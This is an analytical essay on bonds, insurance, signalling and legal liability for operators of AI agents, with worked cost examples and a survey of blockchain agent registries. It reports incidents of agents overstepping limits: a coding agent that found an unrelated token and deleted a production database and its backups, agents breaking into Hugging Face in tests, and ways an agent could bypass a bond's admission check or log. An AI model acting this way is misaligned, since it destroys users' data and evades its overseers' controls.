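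The account's figure of two wrongful payouts leaves out customers who provoke breaches for money. Suppose a session costs $5 and each breach pays a fixed $1,000. The earlier trick works in one session out of twenty, so a customer using it would spend about $100 for each payout. The operator would have to charge more than $50 per session to make the trick unprofitable, which would drive away honest customers. Limiting how often each customer can claim would be cheaper, but the operator would then have to check who its customers are.

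An operator that pays for failures may also refuse useful jobs. Suppose a job saves the customer $60 of work and has a 2% chance of causing a $1,000 payout. The expected payout is $20, so the job is worth doing, but an operator that charges a fixed $15 will turn it down. Raising the price to $25 would leave both sides better off, but an operator that sells a subscription covering every job can't charge more for this one.

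Recourse's admission rules can also be strict. When Bindschaedler and colleagues gave it 3,500 requests containing deliberate faults, it admitted only 13%. It refused most of the others because the repair was unavailable, the evidence was inadequate or the contract didn't cover that type of loss. Ordinary requests should have fewer faults, but an operator with old snapshots or incomplete records might have an agent that is no longer allowed to do much.

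### Why cash deposits favour large firms

A deposit of $87,500 is small for a large software company, but it could be most of a start-up's cash. The start-up probably also pays more to borrow. At an interest rate of 20% instead of 8%, locking up the deposit costs $17,500 a year instead of $7,000.

Large operators also need to deposit less per session, because the number of claims is more predictable over more sessions. The table extends the earlier example, in which 1% of sessions lead to independent claims of $1,000 each. Each deposit is large enough to cover every claim in 99% of months.

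| Sessions per month | Expected claims | Deposit needed | Deposit per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $4,000 | $40.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $18,000 | $18.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $124,000 | $12.40 |

Economists found similar problems with environmental bonds, which a company posts before an activity such as mining and forfeits if it damages the environment. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, working paper 1991; final version in *Ecological Economics*, 1993) draws on research about bonds that workers might post with an employer and identifies three limits: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions.

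For a start-up, the problem is liquidity, or having enough cash for the deposit. Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, likewise points out that a large bond held for a long time can affect who has the resources to undertake an activity.

Moral hazard can affect the side that holds the bond. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking, and a regulator that keeps them has a reason to find pollution. A smart contract gains nothing from a forfeiture, but a marketplace that kept forfeited deposits and chose the verifier would have the same conflict of interest. Paying whoever decides claims a flat fee would help, and so would giving someone else any money left after compensating the victim.

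The law may limit fixed payouts. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment far larger than a reasonable estimate of the loss. An operator that loses $1,000 for a harmless breach could argue that the payout is an unenforceable penalty, but a smart contract may already have paid it.

Shogren and colleagues also considered alternatives from labour economics, such as trust funds and wages that rise over time. An operator could similarly build up a deposit from its earnings. If customers held back 10% of its fees, an operator with $100,000 in annual revenue would have a $10,000 bond after a year without raising cash in advance. But its first customers would have little protection, even though customers know least about new operators.

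### Letting a surety or an insurer pay

Recourse lets a third party post the bond. The third party can be a surety, a company that promises to pay if the operator doesn't and then tries to recover the money from the operator. An insurer normally bears the loss itself.

| Arrangement | Who pays the customer | Who finally bears the loss | What the operator pays beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The operator, from its deposit | The operator | The whole deposit |
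| Surety bond | The surety | The operator, if it can repay the surety | A fee, and sometimes collateral |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, apart from the deductible | A premium |

At an assumed rate of 3% a year, a surety bond would cost the operator in the account $2,625 a year and replace its $87,500 in cash. The operator would still expect to pay for its agent's failures, so it would still have a reason to prevent them. But a surety that doubts a start-up can repay it may ask for collateral, which would leave the start-up short of cash again.

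Insurance weakens the deterrent more. In the earlier example, a $200 test copy cuts the monthly chance of a wrongful deletion from 5% to 1%, which saves an operator with a $10,000 cash bond an expected $400. With insurance and a $1,000 deductible, the test copy saves an expected $40, so the operator has no financial reason to buy it.

The insurer can restore the incentive if it knows whether the operator uses a test copy. Before adding its own costs and profit, it would charge $450 a month for a 5% risk of paying $9,000 and $90 for a 1% risk. The test copy then saves the operator $400 a month through the lower premium and the smaller chance of paying the deductible, as much as it did with the cash bond. If the insurer can't tell who uses a test copy, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same. Alternatively, it can make the test copy a condition of cover and refuse to pay if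 the operator didn't use one.

Insurers already look at such precautions. Armilla, which specialises in AI, tests a customer's models and reviews its risk management before offering cover, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It avoids medical diagnosis and mental health. *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (Hurley, 2025) quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security, who expects insurers to want human approval for sensitive actions, narrow permissions and a record of each agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. Kelley's company sells security for AI agents, so it would benefit from such requirements. An operator that keeps a tamper-evident log would at least have the record already.

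Insurance is a poor substitute for a bond against deliberate misconduct. Many policies exclude intentional acts by the insured company, and an insurer that paid for an operator's thefts would soon go out of business. The exclusion may also cause disputes over harm the company didn't intend. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by Stewarts, a law firm that represents companies in disputes, argues that an agent's apparently deliberate attack shouldn't count as the company's own intentional wrongdoing, but the courts have not settled the question.

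### The insurance market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites the broker Aon as saying that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk they insure. Policies written specifically for AI are still small compared with what the largest companies could owe. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while the head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said the billions of dollars of cover that the biggest developers want doesn't exist. The operator in the account would find $50 million plenty, and the wording of the policy matters more than the amount of cover.

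Silent cover is shrinking. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one. One very broad exclusion, proposed by the insurer W. R. Berkley, would apply to claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The Insurance Services Office is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

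The law firm Jones Day is less worried, and its *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI losses still fall within traditional policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and said it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer insists. Both firms work for companies that buy insurance. Sellers of new AI policies have the opposite interest, and some people in the industry think warnings about gaps in cover are partly a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

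Cyber insurers have moved towards covering AI explicitly, but often for much less than the policy's main limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some specialist policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so an operator that switched to a newer model could lose its cover without noticing.

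Small operators may soon have more choice. Cowbell has announced an insurance policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, it is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. A bond might cover similar breaches.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can cause a serious loss without any of the events that a cyber policy normally requires. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups with one call to the cloud host, Railway, according to a report in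 the AI Incident Database (2026). The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, as recorded in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

At first, the newest surviving copy was three months old. Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

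Infosecurity Magazine points out that cyber policies usually assume an unauthorised person got in. PocketOS's agent used a valid token, so an insurer could argue there was no intrusion to cover. A policy that also covers "system failure" might pay, depending on how it defines the term. If the rental companies sued PocketOS, its professional liability policy would generally require them to show that PocketOS itself had done something wrong, such as leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it.

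A bond can avoid this argument because its rule can forbid deletions without approval. But PocketOS ran the agent, so its bond could compensate only its customers. At the earlier rate of $2 per minute offline, a 30-hour outage comes to $3,600, so the contract would pay each customer the $1,000 maximum. PocketOS would need a bond from Cursor or another supplier to recover its own losses.

Recourse should have blocked the deletion, because the same call destroyed the backups needed for a repair. But it could have done so only if the agent's calls to Railway passed through its software. An agent that finds a spare token may be able to bypass both the admission check and the log.

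### One fault, thousands of claims

Many operators rent the same few models, so one bad update could cause losses at all of them at once. An Aon executive said the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. This could leave an operator's largest possible loss covered by neither its deposit nor its policy.

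If the policy does cover a shared fault, the payment may depend on how the insurer counts events. In the earlier example, a faulty update leads to 1,000 claims of $1,000 each. If the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit per event, and the claims count as one event, the insurer pays $500,000 and the operator pays the rest. If they count as 1,000 events, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Stewarts warns that how events are counted can make cover very valuable or worthless.

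A surety or insurer could post a bond in the smart contract. Until the bond ran out, customers would be paid without waiting for the operator and its insurer to settle how many events had occurred. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave insurer-backed bonds to future work. For losses too large for private insurers, some people in the industry have called for a US government backstop.

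## Leaving the choice to the operator

In the account above, the bonds and logs were optional and added about $3 to the cost of each session. An operator with a reliable agent might still choose to use them, because it expects to lose its bond less often than an operator with an unreliable agent. Customers who understand this can treat the bond as a sign of quality. Michael Spence set out the idea in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). In his model, employers can infer ability from a degree, even if it taught the worker nothing useful, because studying is easier for able workers.

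### When only careful operators post a bond

Suppose customers can't tell a careful operator from a careless one. Over a year, the careful operator has a 1% chance of losing a $10,000 bond, and the careless one has a 10% chance. Locking up the money costs each of them $500. Customers will pay an operator with a bond $1,000 a year more than one without.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
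| Holding cost | $500 | $500 |
| Expected forfeiture | $100 | $1,000 |
| Total cost of the bond | $600 | $1,500 |
| Price premium | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Result of posting the bond | Gains $400 | Loses $500 |

Only the careful operator posts the bond, so customers are right to pay extra for it. In general, this happens when

h + qB < W < h + rB

Here *B* is the bond, *h* is the holding cost and *W* is the premium. The careful operator loses the bond with probability *q*, and the careless operator loses it with probability *r*.

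If the holding cost stays at 5% of the bond, only the careful operator posts a bond between about $6,700 and $16,700. A smaller bond, such as $5,000, costs the careless operator $750, so it still gains by posting one. A $20,000 bond costs even the careful operator $1,200, so neither posts it.

With the $5,000 bond, the premium would fall as careless operators joined. Suppose the market has 100 operators of each kind, and customers value a careful one at $1,000 more than a careless one. Careless operators keep posting bonds until about 33 of them have joined and the premium has dropped to $750, which is what the bond costs them. Three in four bonded operators are then careful, so customers still learn something from the bond, but less than before.

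Wrongful forfeitures can remove the signal. If mistakes add five percentage points to each operator's risk of forfeiture, the bond costs the careful operator $1,100 and the careless one $2,000, and neither posts it. Missed breaches can also remove the signal. If customers can prove only four in ten breaches, the careless operator's risk falls to 4% and its cost to $900, so both operators post a bond.

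A missing bond also doesn't prove that an operator is careless. A careful start-up that pays 20% for capital would spend $2,100 a year on the $10,000 bond and would be better off without it.

The signal works the same way whether a contract destroys the forfeited money or pays it to the customer, since the operator loses it in both cases. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) reports that the designs under discussion for ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard, would destroy it. Moonbeam argues for paying the harmed customer up to the proven damage, so that buyers can judge an unfamiliar operator by its guarantee. That seems right for customers, who would probably pay more for a bond they could collect. But part of the $1,000 premium would then pay for compensation, and only the rest for knowing that the operator is careful.

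### When silence looks suspicious

Once some operators prove that their agents are reliable, customers can infer that the other operators' agents are probably less reliable. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that this kind of inference can push nearly everyone to disclose. Grossman's paper also covered warranties, which resemble bonds.

Suppose five operators offer agents worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 per job to a customer, depending on how often they fail. The customer knows these values but not which agent is which. Each operator can prove its agent's value for free, for example by publishing a log that anyone can check. If none of them does, the customer pays the average, $60. The two best operators then gain by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the other three is $40, so the $60 operator discloses too, and then the $40 operator. Only the worst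 operator has no reason to disclose, and the customer correctly assumes that an agent without proof is worth $20.

This result depends on proof being free. If proof costs $15, the $60 operator still discloses, but the $40 operator would keep only $25 by doing so. It does better by staying silent and taking $30, the average for the last two operators, whom the customer can no longer tell apart.

Proof also has to be hard to fake, and customers have to know that the operator could have provided it. The operator of a new agent may not know how often it will fail. And some registries give silence an innocent meaning. *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, lets an operator list the ways a counterparty can check its agent. An empty list means that the operator uses the registry only to help others find the agent, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in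 *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

People also tend to trust silence too much. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), senders often withheld bad news, and receivers didn't lower their estimates enough when senders said nothing. Alan Mathios (2000) found something similar in US supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them, while most high-fat dressings had no label. The fattest dressings lost market share once the law required labels, which suggests that many shoppers hadn't worked out what the missing labels meant.

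### Trust seals on websites

Benjamin Edelman's "Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications" examined a voluntary signal used by real websites. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe to review their privacy policies and then display its seal. Edelman compared certified sites with other sites that internet users visited, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

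The signalling condition explains how this could happen. TRUSTe did little checking and rarely withdrew a seal, so a bad site could get and keep one almost as easily as a good site. A bad site may also have had more to gain, because well-known shops didn't need a seal to win customers' trust. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's seal, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

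SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure exactly what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send a lot of email. Even so, a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled.

A bond differs from such a seal because a bad operator should lose it more often. But if customers can't detect breaches, or the promise is so weak that it is hard to break, a bond is no better than a seal. It may then attract bad operators if the premium exceeds the cost of locking up the money.

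### Adoption among AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI agents that work under a bond. The nearest evidence comes from blockchain registries, where operators can list their agents and, in principle, invite others to check the agents' work.

Moonbeam repeats a claim from the ERC-8183 discussion that one live system had received only 12 resolution requests across 96,475 registered agents. It doesn't name the system or the person who made the claim, or define a resolution request. The agent count is easier to confirm than the 12 requests. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* has listed agent number 95,658 on the Base blockchain as newly registered, so the claimed total is close to the number of agents on Base.

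Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't follow that operators or customers rejected the system, because most of the registered agents may not do anything. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
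| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations had both a valid file and a declared service. Registering an agent takes little effort, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification lets operators register one without a description and add the description later. Few operators added one after the first day.

Operators inflated the totals in more than one way. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created almost half the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, there were almost no batches, but two template descriptions accounted for 85% of the agents with a usable description. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) warns against treating these as one problem, because a limit on registrations per address would stop a single owner from registering dozens of agents but would not stop registrations spread across many single-use addresses.

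If 15% of the 96,475 agents had a declared service, as on Base in May, about 14,500 could have been working, though declaring a service doesn't mean an agent had paid jobs. If customers disputed 1% of jobs, roughly the rate on Polymarket, 12 requests would be normal for 1,200 jobs. But 12 would be a very bad sign if customers had thousands of complaints and gave up on them. Someone would have to count the paid jobs and the complaints, as well as the requests, to tell which is true.

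Other evidence points towards inactivity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found many registrations but little activity behind most of them. Ordinary wallets also supply most of the feedback in the registries, and agents rarely rate one another, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

Operators also couldn't use the strongest form of checking. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, in which the checker can put money at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed version of this registry running on the three main networks by May 2026.

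Customer ratings were available, but they cost too little to post to be a useful signal. The median cost was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks, and reviewers didn't need to have hired the agent. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake identities. The standard also sets no common scale for ratings. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero. ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging unfiltered ratings, but it leaves others to build a system for judging reviewers, and that system doesn't exist yet.

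Moonbeam concludes that optional verification doesn't happen, because its benefits are spread so thinly that everyone skips it. Its better evidence comes from a related system of its own, where only one of 233 entries that recorded a decision cited a verdict. Those decisions were made, so inactivity can't explain the low number. But this is only one system, and Moonbeam plans to sell guarantees that make verification a condition of payment. Its escrow contracts hadn't launched when it published the post.

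### Bonding only the safe actions

An operator that posts a bond can still choose which actions the bond covers. Under verifiable agent insurance, for example, the operator could promise that its agent will email only listed recipients, without promising anything about deleting files.

Suppose a database agent makes 1,000 calls in a week, and the operator bonds everything except deletions.

| Action | Calls | Possible loss per call | Total possible loss | Bonded |
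|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read rows | 980 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Update a row | 15 | $100 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Delete a table | 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 | No |

The operator can truthfully advertise that it bonds 99.5% of its agent's actions. But the bond covers only 3% of the possible loss.

A counterparty can detect this by asking for a list of the agent's tools and permissions and comparing it with the registered promises. Any tool that can delete data, spend money or send messages should have a promise, a block or a person who approves each use. If the operator shares the log, the counterparty can also add up the possible losses from unbonded calls, as in the table.

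The settings of a promise matter as much as its title. A promise to limit payments is worth little if the limit is $1 million. The smart contract that Hua and colleagues built stores only a hash of the settings, so a counterparty has to ask the operator for the settings and check them against the hash.

An operator that moves risky work elsewhere is harder to detect. Hua and colleagues exclude tasks an agent delegates to another agent that lacks the recording software. The first agent could hand over every deletion, and its log might show the handover but not what the second agent deleted. A counterparty can ask the operator to forbid such handovers or to require the same bond from the second agent.

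If an operator bonds updates but not deletions, a customer may reasonably suspect that the deletions are risky, since the operator has already paid for the recording software. The operator may also have an innocent reason, such as a database without a recovery tool or an action that could leak data. In those cases, it should be able to show that it blocks the action or requires approval for it.

Carroll expects agents with more consequential work to hold larger stakes. Competition might bring this about if customers compared stakes with possible losses. But if customers look only for the word "bonded," an operator gains by posting a small stake even for consequential work.

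### Choice, customer demand or law

The best argument for leaving bonds voluntary is that operators know their own costs. A bond on an agent that looks up opening hours would waste money, and a regulator might not know which agents are like that. Voluntary bonds can also help customers identify careful operators, which they couldn't do by looking at bonds if the law required every operator in the example to post the $10,000 bond. The requirement would still favour careful operators, because the bond would cost them $900 a year less than it would cost careless ones.

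Voluntary bonds do little for bystanders, because customers who pay a premium do so to protect themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, Hugging Face was not a customer, so it had no contract in which to ask for a bond.

Customers who require a bond can adjust its size to the job. A hospital might demand a large bond from an agent that edits patient records and none from an agent that books meeting rooms. Software could enforce the requirement. Moonbeam's planned contract, for example, would accept a job only if the operator's deposit was worth more than the job.

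Small customers usually have to accept an operator's standard terms, but a marketplace can set requirements on their behalf, and an insurer can make such requirements a condition of cover. But an operator may then face different rules from each customer and have to lock up several deposits for the same agent.

A legal mandate can protect bystanders and doesn't rely on customers noticing a missing bond. Governments already require bonds in some trades. US freight brokers, who arrange transport on other companies' trucks, must have a $75,000 bond or trust fund, an amount raised from $10,000 in 2013.

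But AI agents do much more varied work than freight brokers, so a single bond amount would be too high for a scheduling agent and too low for one that administers databases. It would also exclude some careful start-ups. Regulators have almost no data on real losses with which to set a better amount. The methods for deciding claims are also immature, since the best program described earlier missed about a fifth of the benchmark runs that contained violations. A duty to keep logs, like the one the EU will apply to high-risk systems, relies less on these methods than a duty to post bonds.

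The law could also require customers to do the checking. Carroll describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, to require counterparties to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it. An unregistered agent would then have nobody to trade with, even if no regulator had found it. A similar rule could require a bond for certain kinds of work. Such a rule would not protect bystanders from an agent that causes harm without dealing with anyone, such as one that breaks into a website.

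### What operators owe without a bond

An operator that declines to post a bond is still liable under ordinary law. It may also struggle to pass the cost on to the company that supplied its model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms capped liability at a year's fees, so an operator that spent $2,000 a month could usually recover no more than $24,000, even if it proved that the model company had caused a $100,000 loss.

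Newer terms can be stricter. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a US law firm, reports that one large AI company's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term divides responsibility between the two companies, but it generally can't stop an outsider from suing either of them.

Low caps are weak evidence of which models are safest. One fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once, so a generous promise would be risky even for a careful company. The argument about silence does not account for this risk when it implies that a model company that trusted its product should offer better terms than its rivals and win customers.

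The US had no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents when Dickinson Wright published its article on 9 November 2026, but courts can apply older law. US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so an operator can't easily blame the program for acting on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

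Liability is less straightforward when an agent hacks a computer. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and the operator may not have known what its agent was doing. Victims can instead argue that the operator was negligent, but they then have to show that it failed to take reasonable precautions.

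On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to an article by Dickinson Wright, the bill could expose an agent's builders and business users to lawsuits and criminal charges if the agent hacks something. Congress had not passed the bill when the article was written.

If the bill becomes law, it could make bonds more attractive as a way to show that money is available for civil claims, but a bond can't protect anyone from a criminal charge. Dickinson Wright describes the bill mainly in terms of hacking, so it might not apply to an agent that deletes a customer's data using valid permissions, though a bond could still cover that deletion.

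### A liability cap in exchange for a bond

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a different reason for an operator to post a bond. In its formal model, the operator's liability for harm caused by its agent is capped at the bond as long as the operator runs the agent within approved limits. If the operator runs the agent outside those limits, its liability has no cap.

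The people the agent affects decide whether it may run. Each can contribute a special currency to authorise or halt it. The system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which gives more weight to broad support than to one rich backer. For example, five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined weight of 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units has a weight of 36. If support is high enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent gets a licence for a limited amount of computing power. Independent safety tests set an upper limit that votes cannot raise.

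Chandra and colleagues state, but don't prove, that people can treat the size of the bond as a sign of the operator's confidence when they vote. The liability cap may undermine this claim. If a breach would otherwise cost either the careful or the careless operator from the earlier example $50,000 in damages, the $10,000 bond replaces that liability.

| Expected yearly cost | Careful operator | Careless operator |
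|---|---|---|
| No bond, full liability | $500 | $5,000 |
| Bond, liability capped at $10,000 | $600 | $1,500 |
| Saving from posting the bond | −$100 | $3,500 |

The careless operator now has much more reason to post the bond than the careful one. With a $1,000 premium, both would post it, so the bond wouldn't help customers tell which operator is careful. The vote might still keep the careless operator out if people knew its record. The problem is also smaller if the careless operator couldn't pay $50,000 anyway, because the cap is then worth less to it.

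The cap also weakens the incentive to take care. A precaution that reduced the careless operator's risk from 10% to 5% would save that operator $2,500 a year under full liability but only $500 with the bond. The bond would have to be close to the largest likely loss to avoid this.

Victims bear whatever loss the bond doesn't cover. In the model, only harmed people who contributed towards halting the agent receive a share of the forfeited bond. Someone who trusted the agent, or had never heard of it, would get nothing from the bond. A private agreement couldn't remove that person's right to sue, so the cap would require a law, and lawmakers would have to decide whether people who didn't vote should lose that right.

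Chandra and colleagues don't expect a company to adopt the whole system as a commercial product. They think a regulator might require it, a cooperative might choose it because its customers are also its voters, or an AI laboratory might use a reduced version as an internal check. They think it suits an agent that allocates electricity on a local grid, where the people affected are known and most mistakes are reversible. It is a poor fit for personal assistants and general chatbots. Someone still has to decide whether harm occurred, and the researchers haven't solved the problem of an agent manipulating the people voting on it.
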